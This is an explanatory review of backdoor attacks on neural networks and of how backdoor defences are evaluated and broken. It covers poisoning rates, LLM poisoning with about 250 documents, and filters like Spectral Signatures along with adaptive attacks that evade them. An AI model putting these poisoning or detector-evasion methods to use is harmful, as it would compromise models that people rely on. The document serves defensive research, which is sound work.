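# Backdoor defences that failed, and how to establish that a defence fails or holds

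## How backdoors are planted and where defences intervene

A backdoor in a machine-learning model, which some researchers call a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a piece of code that admits anyone who types the attacker's password. In a neural network, the hidden behaviour is stored in the same numerical weights that do the legitimate work, so there is no separate piece of code to look for. The network also performs about as well on ordinary inputs as one without a backdoor. Measuring accuracy on test data, the usual check of a new model, therefore does not reveal the backdoor.

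A backdoor defence is any method for preventing, detecting or disabling such a behaviour in a model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate these defences, covering 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences. Many defences stopped the attacks in the papers that introduced them, then failed when other researchers tested them or when the attacker knew how they worked.

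### One image in a hundred

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, dogs and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker with access to the training set takes 500 images that do not show aeroplanes, adds a small white square to the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". The victim unknowingly trains an image classifier on the altered set. The network learns what dogs and ships look like from the 49,500 untouched images, but it also learns to associate the white square with the label "aeroplane", because the square is all that the other 500 have in common. The trained model recognises a dog in an ordinary photograph, but labels the same photograph "aeroplane" when the square is added to its corner.

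This is essentially the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in *BadNets* (2017), and it is still known by that name. They tested it on handwritten digits and then on traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. Their backdoored detectors misclassified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. One made this error with 95% confidence on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had stuck a yellow Post-it.

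Four quantities describe an attack like this. The trigger function is the edit that the attacker makes to an input. Abad and colleagues write it as $\hat{x} = \varphi(x, t)$, where $x$ is the clean input, $t$ the trigger and $\hat{x}$ the result. In a patch attack, $\varphi$ overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest alone: a square of 3 by 3 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which measures 32 by 32, changes 9 of 1,024 positions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the other standard choice, the blended attack, which lays a faint pattern $k$ over the whole image:

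$$\varphi(x, k) = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)\,x$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes $0.2 \times 200 + 0.8 \times 100 = 120$. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as patterns. Their attack succeeded more often with a higher $\alpha$, so an attacker can use a faint pattern in the training images, which someone may inspect, and a stronger one when attacking the trained model.

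The poisoning rate, $\epsilon = M/N$, is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Here it is $500 / 50{,}000$, or 1%. Published rates need checking because the denominator varies. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) gives the rate of some attacks as a share of the target class and of others as a share of the whole training set. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 500 altered images in one class can be reported as 10% of that class or 1% of the whole set.

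The attack success rate, or ASR, is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{clean inputs that receive their true label}}{\text{all clean inputs}}$$

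*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports an ASR of 99.93% and a clean accuracy of 92.76% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 before any defence. If this ASR was measured on the full test set, which has 9,000 images outside the target class, the network classified about 8,994 of them as aeroplanes when the square was added. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a similar network trained on unpoisoned data reached a clean accuracy of 93.65%. The two networks differ in design, so the 0.89-point gap does not measure the damage from the backdoor, but a victim would be unlikely to notice a gap that small.

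Leaving the target class out of the ASR matters because a model with no backdoor would otherwise score nearly 10% just by classifying the aeroplanes correctly. *Narcissus* (2022), which presents a later attack, explicitly excludes the target class.

A low ASR after a defence is also less than it seems. The defence may have broken the link between the square and "aeroplane" without restoring the right answer, and the dog may now come out as a frog. Wu and colleagues therefore report robust accuracy as well, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. If a defence brings the ASR down to 5% and robust accuracy is 60%, the model still gets the remaining 35% of triggered images wrong in some other way. They also use a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

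$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop that the defence causes. A defence that cuts the ASR from 98% to 8% and clean accuracy from 93% to 83% scores $(0.90 - 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.90$. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, which is easy to misread as half a success. The formula also gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of ASR, which few people who run models professionally would accept.

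### Data, training process, weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by altering its training data, interfering with the training process, or editing the finished weights. These methods differ in how much the attacker must control and what evidence they leave.

Poisoning the data requires the least from an attacker. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set and can only add a few examples, as a dishonest employee might. Their target was a face-recognition system with around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. They got an ASR above 90% by adding 57 photographs, less than 0.01% of the whole set. Each showed a face with the same purple sunglasses pasted on and was labelled with the target person's name. That percentage makes the attack look slightly more impressive than it was. The set held about 470 photographs per person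 on average, so the poison made up about a tenth of the pictures under the target's name, and the training procedure drew equally from every name.

For large language models, the poisoning rate is an even poorer predictor of whether a backdoor takes hold. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger string and then gibberish. A hundred documents did not plant the backdoor, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model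 and 0.00016% for the largest. Over this range, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, but the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the same researchers fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

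An attacker who runs the training can do much more. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design to an outside firm and accepts the trained weights if their accuracy on a private validation set clears some threshold. The attacker can then poison any fraction of the data, which the customer never sees, and change the learning rate or any other setting. The attacker can also fit the trigger and the weights to each other. Wu and colleagues list a family of attacks that optimise the two together, and some of these give every image its own trigger, which leaves no single repeated pattern to search for.

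An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned examples by editing a network's weights. *BadNets* allowed for attackers who set parameters by hand, and it includes a partial case, in which weight edits strengthened a backdoor planted by training. Gu and colleagues first trained a backdoor into a detector for American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded the model might. The backdoor survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They then returned to the American model, found the groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their input weights by 20. After the same retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but also to 68.3% on clean ones. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) writes the whole backdoor into the parameters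 of an already trained network.

### Labels and targets

The attack on CIFAR-10 described above is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the labels. Its weakness, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry pointed out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), is that anyone who finds dogs and ships among the pictures labelled "aeroplane" will suspect something. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that really show aeroplanes, so every label is correct.

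Simply adding a trigger, such as a white square, to correctly labelled images works badly, because a network that already recognises an aeroplane by its wings can classify the image without learning the trigger. In the experiments of *Narcissus*, clean-label versions of BadNets and the blended attack had success rates more than 76% below those of the dirty-label versions at the same poisoning rate. Turner and colleagues addressed this by altering the images so that they still look plausible to a person but are hard for a network to classify, which pushes the network to rely on the trigger. Later work has closed most of the gap. An attack in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) exceeded 90% ASR on CIFAR-10 after changing 1% of the training images, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

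Attacks also differ in which labels they assign to triggered inputs. An all-to-one attack gives them all the same label, such as classifying every image with a white square as an aeroplane. In an all-to-all attack, the wrong label depends on the true one. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to report each digit as the next one up when the trigger was present, so that a 3 became a 4, and it did so on more than 99% of triggered images. For an all-to-all attack, the ASR measures how often the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose for the input's true class. A defender who looks for a single suspiciously common label will not find one in this kind of attack.

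Researchers define "backdoor" differently. *Neural Cleanse*, the paper behind an early defence, reserves the word for a hidden pattern and excludes plain mislabelling, such as teaching a face recogniser to label a picture of Barack Obama as Bill Gates. Chen and colleagues define it more broadly. One of their attacks needed just five poisoned samples, uses a single photograph as the key, and works only on slightly noisy copies of that photograph.

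### Where a defender can act

A defender's options depend on what they have access to, which changes over the life of a model. Wu and colleagues distinguish four stages, as does *TimeGuard* (2026), which extends backdoor defence to time-series forecasting models.

| Stage | What the defender typically has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data, perhaps with a small set known to be clean | Look for altered examples and discard them |
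| During training | The data and control of the training procedure | Train so that suspicious examples have little influence |
| After training | The finished model and usually some clean examples | Test the model for a backdoor, or change it to remove one |
| At run time | The deployed model and the inputs as they arrive | Refuse inputs that seem to carry a trigger, or correct the answer |

Across these stages, defenders filter data, inspect models and repair them. Filtering means finding the examples that carry a trigger, in the training set or among live inputs, and keeping them away from the model. Inspecting means deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor. Repairing means changing a backdoored model so that the trigger stops working but the model stays accurate on clean inputs. Methods that act during training mostly filter examples while the model learns.

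The attacker's route limits which defences the victim can use. Someone who downloads a finished model has no training set to filter, and someone who rents a model through a text interface can't inspect or repair its weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on language models, therefore distinguishes a trainer who controls the data and the training algorithm from a recipient who has only the parameters. It assumes that both know what kind of misbehaviour the attacker is after, which a real defender may not. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, sorts defences by access as well as by stage and aim for the same reason. Most published work takes the recipient's position. Of the defences Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% are applied after training and 33% during it.

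*BadNets* appeared in August 2017 and the blended attack that December, when Chen and colleagues knew of no defence that worked against so few poisoned samples. The first two countermeasures appeared in 2018: Spectral Signatures, which filters training data, and Fine-Pruning, which repairs a model. Wu and colleagues describe an arms race in which defenders build a method on some observation about backdoors, and attackers who know the method soon make that observation false. The clean-label attack of 2019 removed the wrong labels that an inspector might notice. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that its edited weights evaded existing defences, and attributed this to their designers' tacit assumption that backdoors come from poisoning. Whether that result refutes those defences or only shows where they stop applying depends on what their designers had claimed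 for them.

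## Stating what is claimed about a defence

"This defence does not work" may mean that one attack got past one version of the defence or that every version is bound to fail, and these two claims need very different evidence.

### Three claims and their quantifiers

Most defences have settings that the user must choose, such as how many suspicious images to discard. Write $D_c$ for defence $D$ at setting $c$, $A$ for the class of attacks that it is supposed to stop, and $\tau$ for the highest ASR that the defender will accept. A break is then the claim that some attack in the class does better than that:

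$$\exists\, a \in A:\ \text{ASR}(D_c, a) > \tau$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is". The claim that the idea behind the defence fails is much wider. It covers $C$, the set of all reasonable settings and versions, and uses $\forall$, "for every":

$$\forall\, c \in C\ \ \exists\, a \in A:\ \text{ASR}(D_c, a) > \tau$$

The successful attack may differ from one setting to the next. Finally, the claim that the defence holds at setting $c$ is

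$$\forall\, a \in A:\ \text{ASR}(D_c, a) \le \tau$$

A break at setting $c$ refutes the claim that the defence holds at $c$, but it does not show that the idea behind the defence fails, because the defence may hold at another setting.

One successful attack shows that a defence fails, but testing attacks one by one cannot show that it holds, because there are too many. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels allows about $10^{65}$ different triggers (27 numbers, each from 0 to 255), even before counting the choices of position and poisoning rate. Random sampling does not solve this, because an attacker searches for failures deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016)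 argues that, in computer security generally, a failure shows that a system is insecure but no observation shows that it is secure. A proof can cover a whole class of attacks at once, but only under assumptions about what attackers can do.

The claim that an idea fails is open-ended because it covers every setting in $C$. After ten settings have failed, the inventor of the defence can propose an eleventh. A critic therefore needs a reason why every version would fail, for instance that the defence detects a side effect of backdoors which attackers can always remove without weakening the backdoor. $C$ is limited to "reasonable" settings because it would otherwise include a filter that refuses every input, which stops all attacks but leaves the model useless.

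### An invented example

Suppose a defence screens images sent to a deployed classifier and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. It scans each image through a window that the user can set to narrow or wide. The defence and the figures below are invented.

| Setting | ASR, small square | ASR, large patch | ASR, whole-image pattern | Clean images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow window | 3% | 8% | 35% | 2% |
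| Wide window | 14% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The verdict depends on the claim and on the ASR that the defender will accept:

| Claim | Accepting at most 10% | Accepting at most 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Some attack breaks the narrow window | True (whole-image pattern) | True (whole-image pattern) |
| Some attack breaks the wide window | True (small square) | Undecided; none of these three does |
| The idea fails | True of these two settings, undecided for others | Undecided |
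| The narrow window holds | False | False |
| The wide window holds | False | Undecided; it survived three attacks |

At the 10% threshold both settings fail, but no single attack beats both. That suggests a third version, which runs both windows and refuses an image if either detects a trigger. A triggered image gets through only if both windows miss it, so the ASR for each attack can't exceed the lower figure in its column, which is 3%, 6% or 5%. The combined version therefore survives all three attacks at both thresholds, so these attacks no longer count against the idea.

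A defence that uses both windows would also refuse between 4% and 6% of clean images, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. An operator who can accept refusing 5% would have to measure the overlap. If the operator can accept only 3%, the narrow window is the only one of the three versions that qualifies, and the whole-image pattern defeats it at either threshold.

Whether a defence counts as successful can depend on the threshold. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 20%, a target they called generous. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, left an ASR of 28.99% on a backdoor triggered by a photo filter and 28.44% on one triggered by lipstick. Both results were failures, but would have been successes with a threshold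 of 30%. Against a Post-it trigger it left an ASR of 12.39%, a success that a 10% threshold would turn into a failure.

### What a threat model has to fix

The threat model defines the class $A$ and the permitted settings. Carlini and colleagues, writing about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model that has no planted backdoor), divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For backdoors, a usable statement needs at least the following.

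| Element | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What each side can read or change | The attacker adds training images; the defender controls training and has 1,000 clean images |
| Budget | How much the attacker may alter | At most 1% of the training set |
| Goal | Which wrong behaviour counts as success | Every triggered image receives one chosen label |
| Knowledge | What each side knows about the other's methods | The attacker knows the defence but not the random numbers used in training |
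| Utility loss allowed | How much ordinary performance the defence may cost | At most 2 points of clean accuracy |

A claim about a defence has to state what access the attacker and the defender are assumed to have. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives the standard assumption as an attacker who controls the training data, the training process or both. A defence can stop an attacker who controls only the data and still fail against one who runs the training. Defences also differ in what they require of the defender, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and a small amount of extra information can decide whether a defence succeeds. In two of the three cases where Neural Cleanse met the 20% target, Veldanda and Garg had given it the label the attacker was targeting.

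Researchers often don't report a defence's utility loss. Of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed at AI conferences, about 65% reported ASR but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% reported ASR and only 39% reported clean accuracy. This omission hides a common failure, in which the defence makes the model much less accurate on clean data. When they ran defences on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only a training-data filter called Metasift achieved a low ASR with high clean accuracy. The others left the ASR high or cut clean accuracy to almost nothing.

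Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the designers' stated threat model. An attack outside that model may still be important research, because it shows that the defence has limited use, but it does not contradict the designers' claims. By this rule, hand-edited weights break a defence claimed to work against all backdoors, but not one claimed to work only against poisoned data. Veldanda and Garg are stricter and call a defence incomplete unless it deals with "the broadest possible class of attacks". The two positions are compatible if critics distinguish a false claim from one that is too narrow to be useful.

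An attacker can often defeat a defence without leaving its threat model. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) used a simple trigger, a small white square, and evaded Neural Cleanse and two other well-known detectors while keeping the attack success rate above 97%. A defence can also fail without an attack designed around it. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) distinguishes such attacks from failures caused by the defence's sensitivity to the dataset, the model architecture or its own settings. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, worked against a sunglasses backdoor in its own paper, but it failed when Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with different settings, such as the learning rate.

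### Why the attacker is assumed to know the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) traces the maxim through modern cryptography. The reason for it is that a method is hard to keep secret when many people build and use it, and hard to replace once it leaks. Secrecy is rarely an option for backdoor defences, since about 80% of the papers in Abad and colleagues' review came with source code.

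Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep secrets that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker can't extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected outputs from the observed ones.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) applies the principle to backdoor detectors and rules out any scheme that works only while it is secret. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but by their own count about 58% of the defence papers consider such an attacker. Considering one may be weak evidence that a defence holds, because Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial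 Example Defenses* (2020), defeated 13 defences whose designers had already tried attacks adapted to them.

### Who moves last

A player who knows the opponent's method can prepare a reply, and the order of the quantifiers in a claim shows who gets to reply. If defenders always see the attack first, they only need some defence against each attack, and it can be a different one each time. They need a single defence that stops every attack if attackers see the defence first. A field can stop each new attack for years without coming close to a defence that stops them all.

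With adversarial examples, the defender deploys a model before the attacker looks for inputs that fool it, whereas in pure data poisoning the attacker acts first. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied Fawkes, a program that people used to alter their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems trained on the pictures would misidentify the users. The people seeking privacy were the poisoners, and they could not change the pictures a company had already copied, so the company could wait for a better training method. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against MagFace, a face-recognition model published in March 2021.

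A backdoor attacker acts once before the model is deployed and again when it is in use. An attacker who poisons training data must choose the altered examples before the victim trains, and the victim can retrain later with a method that did not exist at the time. When presenting the trigger to the deployed model, however, the attacker can adjust it in response to a run-time filter. An attacker who distributes a finished model can test it against every public detector before uploading it, though the recipient may inspect it with a newer one.

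Moving last helps a defender less if the attacker can predict the move. In the poisoning game in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), the defender trains after the attacker adds the poison, but the attacker knows the full training algorithm and can work out in advance how the defender will respond.

Small changes to the rules of a game between attacker and defender can determine who wins. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game in which the attacker knows the detection strategy and picks a function. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn trigger and builds a second function that almost always agrees with the original but differs on the trigger. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it has. The trigger is random because an attacker who could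 choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

Kerckhoffs's principle can also favour the defender. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) assumes a defender who knows the attack algorithm and lacks only the trigger, the target class and the attacker's random choices. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that a secret key gives a poisoner no cryptographic protection against a defender who can read both the weights and the inputs. If the key arrives with the input, the defender sees it. Otherwise, the key can affect the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The argument does not cover attackers who edit weights or defenders who can only query the model.

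### How much to grant a data poisoner

Researchers disagree about how powerful an attacker a defence should have to withstand. Some hold that a data poisoner who never sees the training run should not be assumed to control it. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) assumes a poisoner who knows neither the training schedule nor the architecture, and calls this the more realistic case.

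*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and only 4.7% exposed both training data and live inputs, which a backdoor attacker usually needs together. Yet 20 of the 32 backdoor papers it compared with these answers assumed that the attacker alters 10–30% of the training data. It concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker". According to Herley's analysis, a successful attack will reveal that defenders were wrong to assume attackers lack some ability, but no observation will ever reveal that they were wrong to assume attackers have it, so unnecessary precautions accumulate.

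Others reply that a defence which relies on the attacker's ignorance gives no lasting protection. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Cinà and colleagues accept that an attacker with complete knowledge is not always realistic, but recommend assuming one when evaluating defences because this shows the worst case. The survey supports this side too. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, and those third parties could have controlled all of the original training. Among respondents who kept their training data closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker may already have altered it.

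Much of this dispute comes from failing to distinguish what an attacker knows from what an attacker controls. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) makes this distinction. Its attacker can only add poison to the data, but has at least partial knowledge of the data, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. Kerckhoffs's principle justifies assuming that a poisoner knows the defence, but not that the poisoner can set the learning rate.

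An attacker can also know the method without knowing how a particular training run will turn out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested attackers who knew the defence, the clean data and the architecture, and who optimised their triggers on their own model. The triggers were less effective on a model trained from different random starting weights. Those weights are a reasonable secret by Carlini and colleagues' test, at least while the model stays private, because the defender can draw new ones for every run. An architecture that a company has built its products around is much harder to replace.

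Whether an attack counts against a defence also depends on who will use the defence. An attack that requires control of the training run counts fully against a method recommended to people who download models. If the designers offered the method only to people who train their own models, the same attack is outside the threat model, and whoever reports it should say so.

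## Filtering out poisoned examples, in training data and at run time

Most filters look for a trigger's effect on a network. Searching a training set for the trigger itself is rarely practical, because the defender does not know what it looks like and it may be a single pixel or a faint pattern. The defender instead trains a model on the suspect data, knowing the model may contain a backdoor, and checks which examples the model processes unusually. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, both from November 2018, work this way. STRIP, from 2019, tests the inputs that reach a deployed model.

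### Activation Clustering

Each layer of a network turns the output of the previous layer into a new list of numbers, the activations. The list from a late layer is the example's latent representation, and in a small CIFAR-10 network it may be only 64 numbers long. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored model gives a real aeroplane and a dog with a white square the same label for different reasons. The aeroplane has wings, while the dog has the features of a dog plus the square. That difference should appear in the activations. Their method has six steps:

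1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label.
4. Compress each list to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists are a poor guide to similarity.
5. Split each group in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its examples, and repeats.
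6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offered three tests. The cheapest compares sizes. In their experiments clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. Another test uses the silhouette score, which for each example is

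$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster. An average near 0 means that the split is arbitrary. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 or less, so no threshold sorted them all correctly.

The most reliable test, which also takes the most computation, is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and then use the new model to classify the excluded examples. The defender divides the number it assigns to their given label by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. For one poisoned digit class, the new model assigned 90% of the excluded examples to their true class and 1% to their given label, a ratio of about 0.01. The ratio for the same class without poison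 was 15.18.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The backdoored review model classified a positive review as negative if it ended with the signature "travelerthehorse". With 10% poison, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also found every poisoned traffic sign and review. It still worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, where k-means might have split the class by digit instead of separating poisoned from clean examples.

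The experiments used high poisoning rates, from 10% to 33% of the target class. On the traffic signs, the attack did not work at 10% or less, so the experiments could not test the filter against an attack that needs very little poison. The paper considered attackers who know the defence, found "no obvious way to circumvent" it within the same threat model, and called for further work.

### Spectral Signatures

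Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two clusters with a score for each example. The defender again trains on the suspect data and groups the latent representations by label. For a class with examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and representations $R(x_i)$, the defender computes the average representation $\hat{R}$ and subtracts it from each one. The next step is to find $v$, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. In the language of linear algebra, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows. The outlier score is the squared projection on that direction:

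$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

If the defender thinks an attacker may have added up to $m$ poisoned examples, the method deletes the $1.5m$ highest-scoring examples from each class and retrains from scratch.

In a small invented example, a class has ten images, each represented by two numbers. The eight clean images sit at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), two at each point. The two poisoned images both sit at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). After centring, the squares of the first coordinates add up to $4 \times 1 + 4 \times 9 + 2 \times 64 = 168$, and those of the second coordinates to $8 \times 9 = 72$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variation is the first axis. The clean images score 1 or 9 and the poisoned ones 64. With $m = 2$ the filter deletes three images: both poisoned ones and one clean one.

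Now suppose the attacker can move the poisoned images closer, to (3, 0). The average becomes (0.6, 0), and the squared deviations along the first axis add up to only 22.4, compared with 72 along the second. The direction of greatest variation is now the second axis, along which the clean images differ from one another. Every clean image scores 9 and both poisoned images score 0, so the filter deletes three clean images and keeps both poisoned ones.

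Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average clean and poisoned representations, $\varepsilon$ the share of the class that is poison, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off exists that fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones fall short of. The rarer the poison, the further away it must lie. At 10% of the class the averages must be about 7.7 times $\sigma$ apart, and at 1% about 24.5 times. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are loose. The filter succeeded in the first version of the invented class even though the gap there was too small for the guarantee.

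The proof assumes a large gap and does not show that training produces one. Tran and colleagues' intuition was that a network amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label, and they supported this with experiments. They added a trigger (a single altered pixel, an X or an L) to 250 or 500 CIFAR-10 images and gave those images the wrong label. In one test, 500 aeroplanes with one grey pixel were labelled "bird", and the trained model classified 89.8% of triggered aeroplanes as birds. The filter left 7 of the 500 in the data. After retraining, that rate fell to 1.5%, against 1.2% for a model trained without the poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, the filter missed 57, yet the rate after retraining was only 2.0%.

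The method wastes clean data because it deletes the same number of examples from every class. With $m = 500$ it discards 7,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean. Clean accuracy did not fall in these experiments, but it might fall where data are scarce.

### The assumption that poison separates

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures work only if the poisoned and clean examples of the target class are separated in latent space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) called this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Tran and colleagues had described the signature as a property of "all known backdoor attacks", which left open whether a new attack could avoid it.

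Similar filters had already failed against attackers who wanted only to make a model less accurate. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which appeared in the same month as both backdoor filters, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked methods that delete anomalous points before training, including one that uses singular vectors. Their attacker searches for the most damaging points that will pass the filter. Placing the poisoned points close together helps them pass, because each then has near neighbours and looks ordinary. They concluded that there was room for better implementations of theoretically grounded defences and for new ones.

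Evidence soon appeared that poisoned and clean examples do not always separate in backdoor attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger, and tested Spectral Signatures on about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Although the researchers specified which class contained the poison and let the filter flag 135 images, it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes, and almost half in the best case. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), cited the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where the representations do not separate well. Tran and colleagues had removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, so separation probably depends on the network and the statistic as well as on the trigger.

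Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2023) set out to remove the separation. Attackers who control training had already done so by adding that goal to the training objective, but neither 2018 filter claimed to stop such attackers. Qi and colleagues only altered data, which is the threat model that both filters' designers had stated.

Their attack changes ordinary poisoning in two ways. First, it leaves many triggered images with their correct labels. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to 300 images, relabels 150 as "aeroplane" and leaves the other 150 labelled as dogs, ships and so on. A model that relied on the trigger alone would get those other 150 wrong, so it has to weigh the trigger against everything else in the image. The model's representations of the poisoned images then keep more of the ordinary features and lie closer to those of clean images.

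This hides the backdoor but also weakens it. The attacker compensates by using faint, partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger at run time. In the "adaptive blend" attack, the trigger is a whole-image pattern cut into 16 pieces. Each altered training image gets a random half of the pieces at an opacity of 0.15, and the run-time trigger has all 16 at 0.2. In the "adaptive patch" attack, each altered training image gets one of four semi-transparent patches, and two solid patches together activate the backdoor at run time. Varying the triggers also keeps the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

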